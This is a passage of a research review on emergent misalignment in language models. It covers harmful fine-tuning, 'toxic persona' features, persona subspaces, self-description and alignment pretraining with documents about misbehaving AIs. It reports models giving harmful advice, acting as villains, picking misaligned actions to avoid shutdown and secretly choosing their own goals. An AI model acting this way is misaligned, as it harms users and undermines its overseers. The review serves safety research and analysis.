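The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before answering, for insecure code and for inaccurate replies about health, law and car maintenance. The model became misaligned in many of these settings. A reward gives the model only one number per attempt, not a bad reply to copy, so Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because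 the model already represents it. In its reasoning, the retrained model sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

Here the lack of safety training did matter. Helpful-only versions of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts, because it can be rewarded only for replies it already sometimes writes.

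### Comparing the model before and after

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a short list of ingredients:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here h is the activation for one token, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the strength of that direction in this token. The autoencoder had 2.1 million directions but could use at most 64 per token. That limit tends to produce features a person can recognise.

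They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o as it processed pretraining documents. They expected the representations that govern generalisation to form during pretraining. They then used the same autoencoder on the finished assistant, in four steps.

1. They ran GPT-4o and a misaligned version of it on the same 44 test prompts and recorded the average strength of every feature.
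2. They ranked the features by how much they had strengthened, averaging over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They added each candidate's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether it became misaligned, and subtracted the direction in the misaligned models to see whether they recovered. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
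4. They read the documents and chats in which the remaining features were most active.

Ten features remained. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI's published examples include a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing into a crowd, a schemer in fan fiction, and a character who boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women. In chat logs, the feature is most active on offensive requests and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone without scruples.

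Some of these documents are not themselves nasty. The introduction to the airmen's transcript calls it disturbing, and another strong example is a newspaper report about an award that shames people for sexist remarks. The feature seems to respond to the character who is speaking, whether or not the surrounding text criticizes that character.

Steering GPT-4o towards this persona feature made it answer like a comically evil villain and recommend more crimes, but it did not make more factual errors. Steering misaligned models away from the feature almost eliminated misalignment in those fine-tuned on insecure code, and partly reduced it in those fine-tuned on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of deliberately terrible advice. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong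 advice, which fits their absurd answers.

The researchers kept only features that could be steered in this way, so successful steering doesn't by itself prove that fine-tuning works through them. The rise in the toxic persona feature is better evidence, because the size of the rise separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the synthetic advice and code datasets.

The origin of the feature matters most for the comparison with 4chan. If a model learns in pretraining what villains and bigots sound like, that one representation could explain both findings, because a later corrective step could use it to find and suppress abuse, and harmful fine-tuning could strengthen it. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so their experiment can't show whether a model pretrained on cleaner text would have a weaker toxic persona feature or be harder to misalign.

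### Restoring alignment with good examples

The damage was easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. OpenAI reports that 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code, one for every fifty bad examples, brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score back to 0%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 steps.

Wang and colleagues also found traces of the earlier training. On a broader set of tests, all kinds of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice seems to have suppressed the bad character without removing the habit of writing insecure code.

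If toxic pretraining makes models easier to correct, it might also reduce the number of good examples needed here, but nobody has measured that.

### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for features after fine-tuning had caused misalignment and picked those that best controlled it. In July 2026, Nadaf reported a stricter test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fixing the directions in advance using only the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

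Nadaf had the model write a reply under a neutral instruction, then read that reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the reply was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the instruction described the speaker. For each of four fields, he summarised these differences by four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The directions were largely the same across fields, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets of directions.

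If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace, then

h′ = h − VVᵀh

removes whatever part of the activation h lies within it. Nadaf applied this throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, so the model had to learn without using those directions. He also tried several other interventions, each with its own comparison.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
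|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Removing it from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Removing it from a misaligned model while it answers | Down by about a third | No reduction when removing a random subspace |
| Adding it to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None when adding a random direction |

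The random subspace result shows that the benefit depends on which directions are removed. Nadaf's directions partly overlapped with a known "assistant" direction, so he worried that removing them might be damaging the assistant persona. He took out the overlap and repeated the removal, and misalignment stayed at zero.

The experiment has two serious limits. First, the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0.00. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, which would explain why it didn't become one. Second, the random subspace had the right number of dimensions but probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it would have disrupted the model less.

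The subspace is "pre-existing" in the sense that it was there before the harmful fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training. Pretraining may have created the subspace, or post-training may have sharpened it while teaching the model to be a careful assistant. Nadaf lists extracting the subspace from a base model among the most valuable experiments still to do. For now, the autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained on a base model is better evidence that pretraining plays a part.

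### Models that act harmfully but call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character, we might expect the model to describe itself as malicious too. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether it does depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

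The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice picked the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet on 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively, at least one in ten of their answers was harmful. When the insecure-code model had to tell its own answer from a substitute, it chose correctly 97% of the time for harmless answers but only 14% of the time for very harmful ones.

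This counts against the idea that every harmful dataset brings out the same fully villainous character. It is less of a problem for a looser version of the persona account, because a model's description of itself is just more text it produces, and a deceitful character would also claim to be good. Weckauff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost at right angles in every model.

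Either reading fits easily with pretraining. A pretraining corpus includes confessed villains, but also swindlers and quacks who present themselves as honest, so a model has many chances to learn the traits separately. A base model, however, has no default character to ask about. If the traits are separable, a pretraining corpus could strengthen or weaken the link between them, and the effect would carry over into fine-tuning.

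### The loss of distinct personas

Another explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four large models to answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. Each model rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times per character. The researchers compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

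After fine-tuning on insecure code, the answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The same character's answers to the same item also became less consistent. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same format, so a general breakdown can't explain the change.

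Costa and Vicente then gave one model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 character descriptions and measured how its activations varied between them. They used the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along the i-th independent direction. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. The ratio was lower after insecure code than in the original model or after secure code, most clearly in the final layers. The model seemed to have fewer ways of telling characters apart.

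Much of the behavioural change also occurs with harmless data. The measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after secure code. "Collapse" describes one of the results poorly, because the average answers of different characters moved further apart. Costa and Vicente interpret this as the characters becoming cruder and losing the gradations between them. They present the damage as occurring in addition to the shift towards a darker assistant, which could happen with or without it.

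Their account suggests why toxic pretraining would be safer. To predict a corpus in which one document in ten is a hostile forum thread, a model has to keep hostile writers distinct from everyone else. Fine-tuning on six thousand replies of a single kind doesn't reward the model for keeping other characters intact. If this is right, part of the harm comes from the fine-tuning data being so uniform, which would explain why fine-tuning on secure code causes some of it too. The questionnaire would be a simple test for models pretrained on 4chan posts, but Costa and Vicente studied only fine-tuning.

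### Training a model against its own beliefs

The newest competing explanation, from November 2026, attributes the harm to a conflict between the model's answers and what it treats as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports that contained no harmful content. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from the mildest (the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid) to the most extreme (it floats in the Gulf of Mexico).

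The more implausible the answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning on them. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free text but still assigned more probability to the true answer in multiple-choice questions.

This result alone doesn't separate the effect of belief from that of persona, because an assistant that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea is also more obviously trolling than one that confuses two capitals. So Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent facts and taught a false version of each in two ways. For the first dataset, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these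 instructions before fine-tuning on the replies. The second dataset made the model believe the claim more deeply, and for 11 of the 12 facts it caused less misalignment. Among models trained on the first dataset, those that still believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, leaving out one outlier).

That is strong evidence that disbelief matters, but it fits the persona account quite well, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The models' internal changes also support that account, with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative ambition rising most. The teaching control fits too, because a programmer who supplies a security hole on request isn't deceiving anyone.

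Conflict with the model's beliefs does not fully explain the misalignment. The lists of evil numbers caused misalignment even though they contradicted nothing the model believed. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones, which the model should have disbelieved more. However, they excluded absurd answers, which may have hidden some of the effect.

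At the start of pretraining, the model has no beliefs for false text to contradict. Later, a false document may still not conflict with the model's beliefs, because the model only has to predict that this author makes this claim. It can learn that some people on a forum deny the moon landings without coming to deny them itself. An assistant reply leaves less room to separate the author's beliefs from the model's, since the assistant is the author. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers and did not test midtraining or plain documents, so this remains a prediction. The same reasoning gives a reason to expect less damage from toxic text than from harmful data at any stage, because an insult often makes no claim that the model could disbelieve.

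## The same documents early or late in training

The experiments on 4chan posts and on bad advice differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer by giving models of the same design the same kind of unwanted text at different points in training. The text's voice and subject stayed fixed, but its amount and its share of the data changed along with the stage, which makes the results harder to interpret.

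### Documents about misbehaving AIs

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on another 50 billion. The unwanted text was a set of documents that language models wrote about AI systems that do the wrong thing. Tice and colleagues took 2,671 scenarios from essays, podcasts and blogs on AI safety and generated nearly 2,800 such documents for each. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. One of the documents is a textbook chapter in which the AI secretly chooses its own goals. Others are news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each explains what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

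None of these documents is toxic. The chapter on successor design is polite and contains nothing that a toxicity filter is meant to remove. The documents resemble the forum posts in format, since they describe in the third person what some AI did and never address a user as an assistant would. But their subject is more relevant to the model, because developers will later tell it that it is an AI.

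The researchers trained one model on these documents in both pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the data in each. They trained a second on them only in midtraining, also at about 1%. For a third, they used the documents only in a short run of continued pretraining on a billion tokens, half from these documents and half from repeated midtraining data. They trained two comparison models without synthetic documents, and for one of these they also filtered out most existing text about AI.

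The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid being shut down. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Each option came first half the time, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%.

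All the models then had identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. About 110,000 of the conversations covered safety, but not the particular risks in the test. The table gives results for the questions that match the documents' scenarios.

| Model | Synthetic text about misbehaving AIs | Before post-training | After post-training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
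| Baseline | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | −9.8 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 50.8% | 26.9% | −23.9 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | 67.2% | 44.6% | −22.6 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | −27.8 |
| AI text filtered out | None | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.1 |

Before post-training, the documents made every model trained on them more misaligned, especially when they came last. After post-training, the two models with only late exposure were still about ten points worse than the baseline, while the model with exposure throughout was eight points better.

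Because of that reversal, Tice and colleagues connect their work to the 4chan experiment, where the models that had read toxic posts also started out worse than the clean model but ended up better after correction. They suggest that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to represent what it should avoid, and that post-training can then use that representation. The reversal also held with a different prompt and different questions. When the prompt told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, the rates were 26.8% for exposure throughout and 41.0% for the baseline. On 1,503 further questions, which came from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents, the rates were 19.0% and 29.2%.

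### What early exposure added

The "throughout" model was trained on the same half-billion synthetic tokens in midtraining as the "midtraining only" model, plus five billion in pretraining. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a large amount of early exposure to the same late exposure. It can't show how early exposure alone compares with late exposure, because no model in the experiment was trained on the documents only early.

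Of the three models, the one that read eleven times as much bad text was the least misaligned, both before and after post-training, so the harm from bad text does not simply accumulate.

Recency doesn't explain this either. Suppose that every later training step undoes a small fraction k of what a document taught. After n more steps, the share that remains is

(1 − k)ⁿ

Pretraining took about 119,000 steps, midtraining about 12,000 and continued pretraining about 240. Suppose k is 0.0001. A document from the middle of continued pretraining then keeps 99% of its effect to the end of that stage. By the end of midtraining, a document from the middle of midtraining keeps about 55% of its effect, and one from the middle of pretraining keeps less than 0.1%. This fits the order of the two late models, which scored 67.2% and 73.5%. But it also implies that the five billion early tokens had almost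 no effect by the end. The "throughout" model should then have scored about 67% too, whereas it scored 50.8%.

Early exposure therefore seems to have weakened the effect of the late documents. One possible reason is that training changes a model most where it predicts badly. After five billion tokens of such documents, the "throughout" model could presumably predict them well, so half a billion more changed it little. The "midtraining only" model was first trained on them just after the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had risen to nearly 19 times its value at the end of pretraining. This explanation, which nobody has tested, doesn't require the early documents to have given the model a cleaner concept of misalignment.

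The claim that exposure makes post-training work better also needs some care. Post-training lowered the "throughout" model's rate by 23.9 points and the "midtraining only" model's by 22.6, nearly the same amount. The gap between them was already 16 points before post-training. Every model that had read the documents improved a lot compared with the baseline, but these models also had more room to improve.

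Post-training seems in general to pull models towards a middling rate. It even made some of them worse. Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents about AIs that behave well, and after continued pretraining on these, one model had a rate of 0.9%. Post-training raised it to 15.2%. A straight line through ten of their eleven models, leaving out the one that read about misbehaving AIs throughout, gives

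rate after ≈ 15 + 0.43 × rate before

with both rates in per cent. The baseline and the two models with late exposure to misbehaving AIs lie within about a point of this line, so the general pull accounts for their results without any special benefit from exposure. For the "throughout" model, the line predicts 37%, ten points above the actual 26.9%. None of the other ten misses by more than about six and a half points. So there is probably something to explain here, though a miss of ten points among eleven models isn't overwhelming evidence.

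With documents about well-behaved AIs, the model exposed to them only in midtraining had a misalignment rate of 24.2% after post-training, and the model exposed throughout had a rate of 13.2%. Adding early exposure lowered the final rate by 11 points with these documents and by nearly 18 with documents about badly behaved AIs, so early exposure doesn't seem to help only when the documents show AIs behaving badly. Both kinds set an aligned action beside a misaligned one and explain the choice, so perhaps learning to tell the two apart helps. That would be compatible with the explanation Li and colleagues gave for 4chan. It would not be a reason to add documents about misbehaving AIs, since the documents about well-behaved AIs led to about half the final misalignment rate.

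Other researchers have drawn different lessons about timing from these results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about compassion, suggests that data learned last may be more salient to the model, but also cites the finding that late placement is somewhat less effective. Both readings are defensible, because late documents changed the base models most, while the documents about good behaviour had the largest lasting effect when training included them from the start.

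### One run and a choice of two answers

Each model took around 20,000 GPU hours to train, and Tice and colleagues trained each one only once. Their standard errors, mostly between one and two points, reflect variation across the eight versions of the prompt. They don't measure how much the rates would vary if someone repeated the training with a different random seed, so a difference of eight points between two runs could be partly luck.

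The harm from late exposure has somewhat better support than the benefit from exposure throughout training, because the benefit rests on one model and the harm also appeared in an earlier run. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* describes a model trained on 400 million tokens about misbehaving AIs in midtraining only. Its misalignment rate was 61% before post-training and 60% afterwards, compared with 41% and 46% for the baseline.

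The draft also shows how easily single runs can mislead. It reported that harmless further fine-tuning made some post-trained models revert to their earlier misalignment rates. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data, and they added a note that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the larger test, they fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the rates, including the low rate of the "throughout" model, stayed roughly where post-training had left them.

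This model's misalignment rate fell substantially over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8.4 billion tokens, even though the share of documents about misbehaving AIs was the same as in pretraining. Tice and colleagues have no explanation and found no obvious mistake in their set-up. Midtraining introduced a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the model may partly have been learning to handle the test format, but the other models read those questions too. Whatever the cause, the rate began to fall before anyone had tried to correct the model, which fits badly with the idea that the documents help by making correction more effective.

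The test is simple. A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly when it has to generate its own action, and 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak for more realistic tests. But guessing can't explain the key result, because a model that had merely become worse at choosing would drift towards 50% rather than fall to 27%.

How closely the documents resemble the questions also matters. A commenter on the draft of *Alignment Pretraining* asked whether its results came from the order of the data or from its content, and suspected that much of the effect came from this resemblance. The commenter cited another of the researchers' experiments, in which midtraining on public-domain novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion had far less effect than documents built around the test scenarios. However, the pattern over stages holds on the textbook questions,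 where the final rates were 19.0% for exposure throughout, 37.9% for midtraining only and 39.0% for continued pretraining only.

### Removing text about AI

The filtered model, which had hardly any exposure to bad examples, ended up better than the baseline, at 30.8% against 34.9%. With the prompt that called the models AI assistants, the gap was nearly ten points (31.4% against 41.0%). If exposure to bad examples helps a model in the end, the filtered model should have ended up worse than the baseline.

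Post-training barely changed the filtered model. A defender of the exposure account could reply that this is expected if the model lacked a concept for post-training to work with, and that it ended up ahead only because it started so far ahead. This is a fair reply, but it supports only part of the claim. The 4chan experiment found that exposure made the model easier to change and also made the final model better, and the first effect might occur without the second.

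The filtered and "throughout" models also differ in the kind of text they were trained on, not just the amount. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, using terms as general as "OpenAI" and "transformer", along with any document that contained both a term such as "robot" or "AI" and, anywhere in its text, a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It caught a news report on the ethics of military AI and a podcast that was mostly advertising a networking course. The filter therefore removed a loose mixture of technical writing, journalism and science fiction that the baseline was trained on. The synthetic documents were dense and explicit, and always discussed the option that the AI had rejected. Ordinary AI text might do some harm because it associates AI with menace and rarely explains what a better AI would have done, while explicit documents might also teach the difference between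 good and bad behavior. Testing this would require varying the amount of one kind of text while keeping the other fixed.

### Late exposure in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about misbehaving AIs and another on the same amount about well-behaved AIs, with nothing else mixed in. A third copy skipped this step. They then post-trained all three for mathematical reasoning and coding, without any safety training.

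On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than those of the smaller models. That order did not hold on less similar tests. In seven evaluations of chat behaviour, both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the one trained on none of them. On a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs scored highest. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

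So a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs only late could also end up no worse than the baseline, and sometimes better. OpenAI's hypothesis is similar to the 4chan explanation. Documents about misalignment may make such failures more salient, which helps the model learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. But documents about good behaviour also improved the chat results, which suggests that the benefit comes from the subject of the text rather than from bad examples in particular. The comparison model also had no extra training, when it could have been trained on 340 million tokens about something else.

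The effect of these documents on the finished model depends at least as much on post-training as on the stage at which the model reads them. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that its method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training used for commercial models.

### When later data overrule earlier data

A small amount of late data can overrule a large amount of early data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented setting where a model assigns ships to trade routes by either following a charter of rules or choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice. When the two later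 conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the same fine-tuning, a model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time.

Then they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the charter and the price conflicted and the assistant chose the cheaper crew. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though the midtraining documents contained over two thousand times as many tokens as the changed examples. In ordinary conversation, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before.

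The experiment involves nothing toxic or harmful, but it resembles the puzzle about bad data in that a few thousand late examples can have an effect that billions of early tokens don't. Those examples also had the advantage of being in the assistant turn and in the same format as the test. Many of the midtraining documents showed models following the charter, but not in an assistant's reply to a user. Baines and colleagues varied the amount and content of the midtraining text and the mix of fine-tuning examples. They did not place the same 164 examples early, so they can't separate the effect of recency from that of format.

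Their result with the unchanged examples shows that early documents do matter when the fine-tuning data fits two motives equally well, because what the model learned earlier then determines which motive it adopts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a similar effect on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers midtrained models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model extended those preferences to art, transport and politics according to the values in its own documents. This pattern held on average over four training seeds.

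Early documents may therefore affect the outcome a great deal when later examples are ambiguous, but only a little when they are clear. Bad medical advice to a trusting user is a fairly clear example. If this reasoning carries over, pretraining documents should do little to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning.

### Harmful fine-tuning after different pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning four of their post-trained models, each on three sets of harmful replies: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The models were the baseline, the filtered model, and the two trained throughout on text about misbehaving or well-behaved AIs. A judge then graded the models' answers to the usual open questions by the 30-and-50 rule.

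All twelve fine-tuned models became broadly misaligned. The rates varied, but no kind of pretraining consistently led to lower ones. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs had the lowest misalignment rate of the four, 13.2% on the multiple-choice test. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, it answered the question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

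This experiment varies the pretraining text and keeps the harmful fine-tuning fixed, so it is the most direct evidence on whether the two findings interact. It counts equally against the hope that pretraining on a lot of text about misalignment helps a model resist becoming misaligned and the fear that it makes the model more vulnerable. A commenter on the draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had also argued that a model with no knowledge of AI misbehaviour might generalise worse once it was trained on examples of it, because it would lack the context to interpret what it was learning. The filtered model showed no consistent sign of that.

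The test could have missed a modest effect. Each harmful dataset was large enough to misalign every model, and differences between the models might appear only with fewer examples or a mixture of good and bad ones. The pretraining documents were also about AIs making high-stakes decisions, not about careless doctors or reckless financial advisers. No one has yet run the same test on a model pretrained on 4chan posts.

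Other evidence suggests that pretraining affects how misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that test questions produced in models before any harmful fine-tuning. Activations from both the pretrained model and the finished assistant predicted how aligned the answers would be after that fine-tuning. So how a model represents a question after pretraining is related to how badly fine-tuning will affect its answer. However, this is a correlation across questions, and we can't tell from it which pretraining text would change the outcome.

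Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did vary the pretraining data, in an artificial setting small enough to control completely. They trained GPT-2-small, a very small language model, from scratch on sequences of tokens that stand for chains of ideas. A domain determines which ideas can follow one another, and a task determines which idea the model should return. Every task has two possible answers, such as the last idea in the chain and the first. The researchers simply labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", so the misaligned answer is not itself harmful or rude.

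They pretrained models on different mixtures of the two answers, taught each model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. To measure the spread, they looked at the same task in other domains and calculated

Δv₂ = misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning − misaligned answers before it

with both terms in per cent of all answers. As the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the results were as follows.

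| Task | Spread at 32.5% misaligned pretraining data | Spread at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Between 15% and 18% over the whole range | Between 15% and 18% over the whole range |
| Hardest | About 7% | About 15% |

On the hardest task, the misalignment rate in the other domains grew from 20% to 37% of the rate in the fine-tuned domain, so greater misalignment in the fine-tuned domain doesn't fully explain the wider spread. Askin and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to misaligned answers can make misalignment from later harmful fine-tuning spread more widely, especially on tasks that the model hasn't learned well. In an earlier abstract of *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, they claimed more generally that "pretraining composition shapes later misalignment", which the result for the easiest task doesn't support.

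Another of their experiments suggests a reason. Across six tasks, misalignment spread further when the model had learned the task well, perhaps because it then used the same internal computation in every domain. More practice with the misaligned answer could therefore have increased the spread from a hard task but not from an easy one, which the model would have learned well anyway.

This is the only one of these experiments in which more bad pretraining data worsened the effects of harmful fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about moderate amounts of toxic text. Even at the lowest setting, nearly a third of the pretraining data was misaligned, which is more than the highest share of 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used. At the highest setting, the model saw no aligned answers before its alignment training. The pretraining examples also had the same form as the fine-tuning examples, a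 prompt followed by an answer, whereas a forum post or a news story about a rogue AI doesn't show the model how to answer a prompt.

More recent work tries to use midtraining to control how misalignment spreads, rather than relying on good examples to prevent it. Young summarises a follow-up from Geodesic in which researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that can be misaligned in one marked mode but behave well outside it. This made the misalignment generalise selectively. O'Brien, a co-author of *Alignment Pretraining*, called the results of the group's attempts to explain away bad behaviour in advance "modestly positive" and not yet ready for production use.

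## The same web content as documents and as assistant replies

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) kept the training stage fixed, whereas the experiments on timing varied it. They fine-tuned finished assistants on web pages about villains, manipulation and abuse, and separately on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages. Each set made up 100% of the fine-tuning data and covered the same subjects, so the main difference was the wording.

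### From persona features to web pages

The researchers first misaligned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) in the usual way, by fine-tuning copies of each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They fine-tuned other copies on good answers in the same field. By the 30-and-50 rule, misalignment rates were between 16.67% and 35.00% after training on the harmful answers, and at most 0.42% after training on the good ones.

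They then looked for persona features with sparse autoencoders, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. But they compared each misaligned model with the copy trained on good answers, not with the original model. For each feature i they calculated

Δᵢ = average strength in the misaligned copy − average strength in the well-behaved copy

A feature that strengthens only because the training was about medicine strengthens in both copies and cancels out.

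From the 200 features that rose most in each field, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation, and used them to steer the well-behaved models. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. The strongest, a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, produced a misalignment rate of 62.08%, well above any rate from fine-tuning. Choosing features by their descriptions is subjective, but features drawn at random from the same lists almost never caused misalignment.

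To find out what kind of text these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. They scored each page y by the average strength of feature i over its tokens:

Zᵢ(y) = (1 / |y|) Σ aᵢ(yₜ)

Averaging gives a higher score to a page that is about a villain throughout than to one with a single lurid sentence. The highest-scoring pages included fan descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abusive relationships, reports about vigilantes, and sarcastic opinion posts. Many of these pages would not harm anyone who relied on them, and an account of escaping a controlling partner might even serve as a warning.

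This ranking doesn't prove that the features came from such pages. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Dolma 3 is a stand-in, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 pages for each of 23 features, the targeted feature became stronger in 21 cases.

### Three ways of presenting the pages

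The main experiment used pages for three of the features, and each version put the text in the assistant turn.

- **Raw pages.** The user's prompt was always "Tell me about this", and the reply was the page as it stood.
- **Cleaned-up pages.** A language model wrote a question that the page could answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed share buttons, bylines and similar debris, with instructions to keep the content, tone and meaning.
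- **Model-written pairs.** GPT-4o-mini used the page only as a seed, and wrote both a new question and a new answer.

Training on raw pages gave the worst results, with answers that often looked like web pages and had little connection to the question. The next table gives results for the other versions, with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate as the standard bad-advice training. Each cell gives the misaligned share of all answers, followed by the incoherent share.

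| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up pages chosen by feature | 2.29%, 73.33% | 4.58%, 32.08% |
| Random web pages | 3.75%, 66.25% | 1.67%, 37.08% |
| Model-written pairs from chosen pages | 6.25%, 16.25% | 10.42%, 9.58% |
| Model-written pairs from random pages | 3.75%, 9.17% | 3.96%, 8.75% |
| Standard bad advice (5,400 examples) | 16.67–27.50%, 7.08–15.42% | 25.42–35.00%, 3.75–7.08% |

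The 4.58% for Gemma 3 was the highest rate that cleaned-up pages produced in any model, and almost a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The model-written pairs reached 10.42% in Gemma 3 with under 10% incoherent. Pairs written from the pages chosen for Gemma 3 also worked in Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% with only 5% incoherent when trained at a lower learning rate.

The pairs still did much less damage than standard bad advice, but there were far fewer of them. With 16 examples per training step, 1,000 pairs amount to about 63 steps, compared with about 338 for the bad advice.

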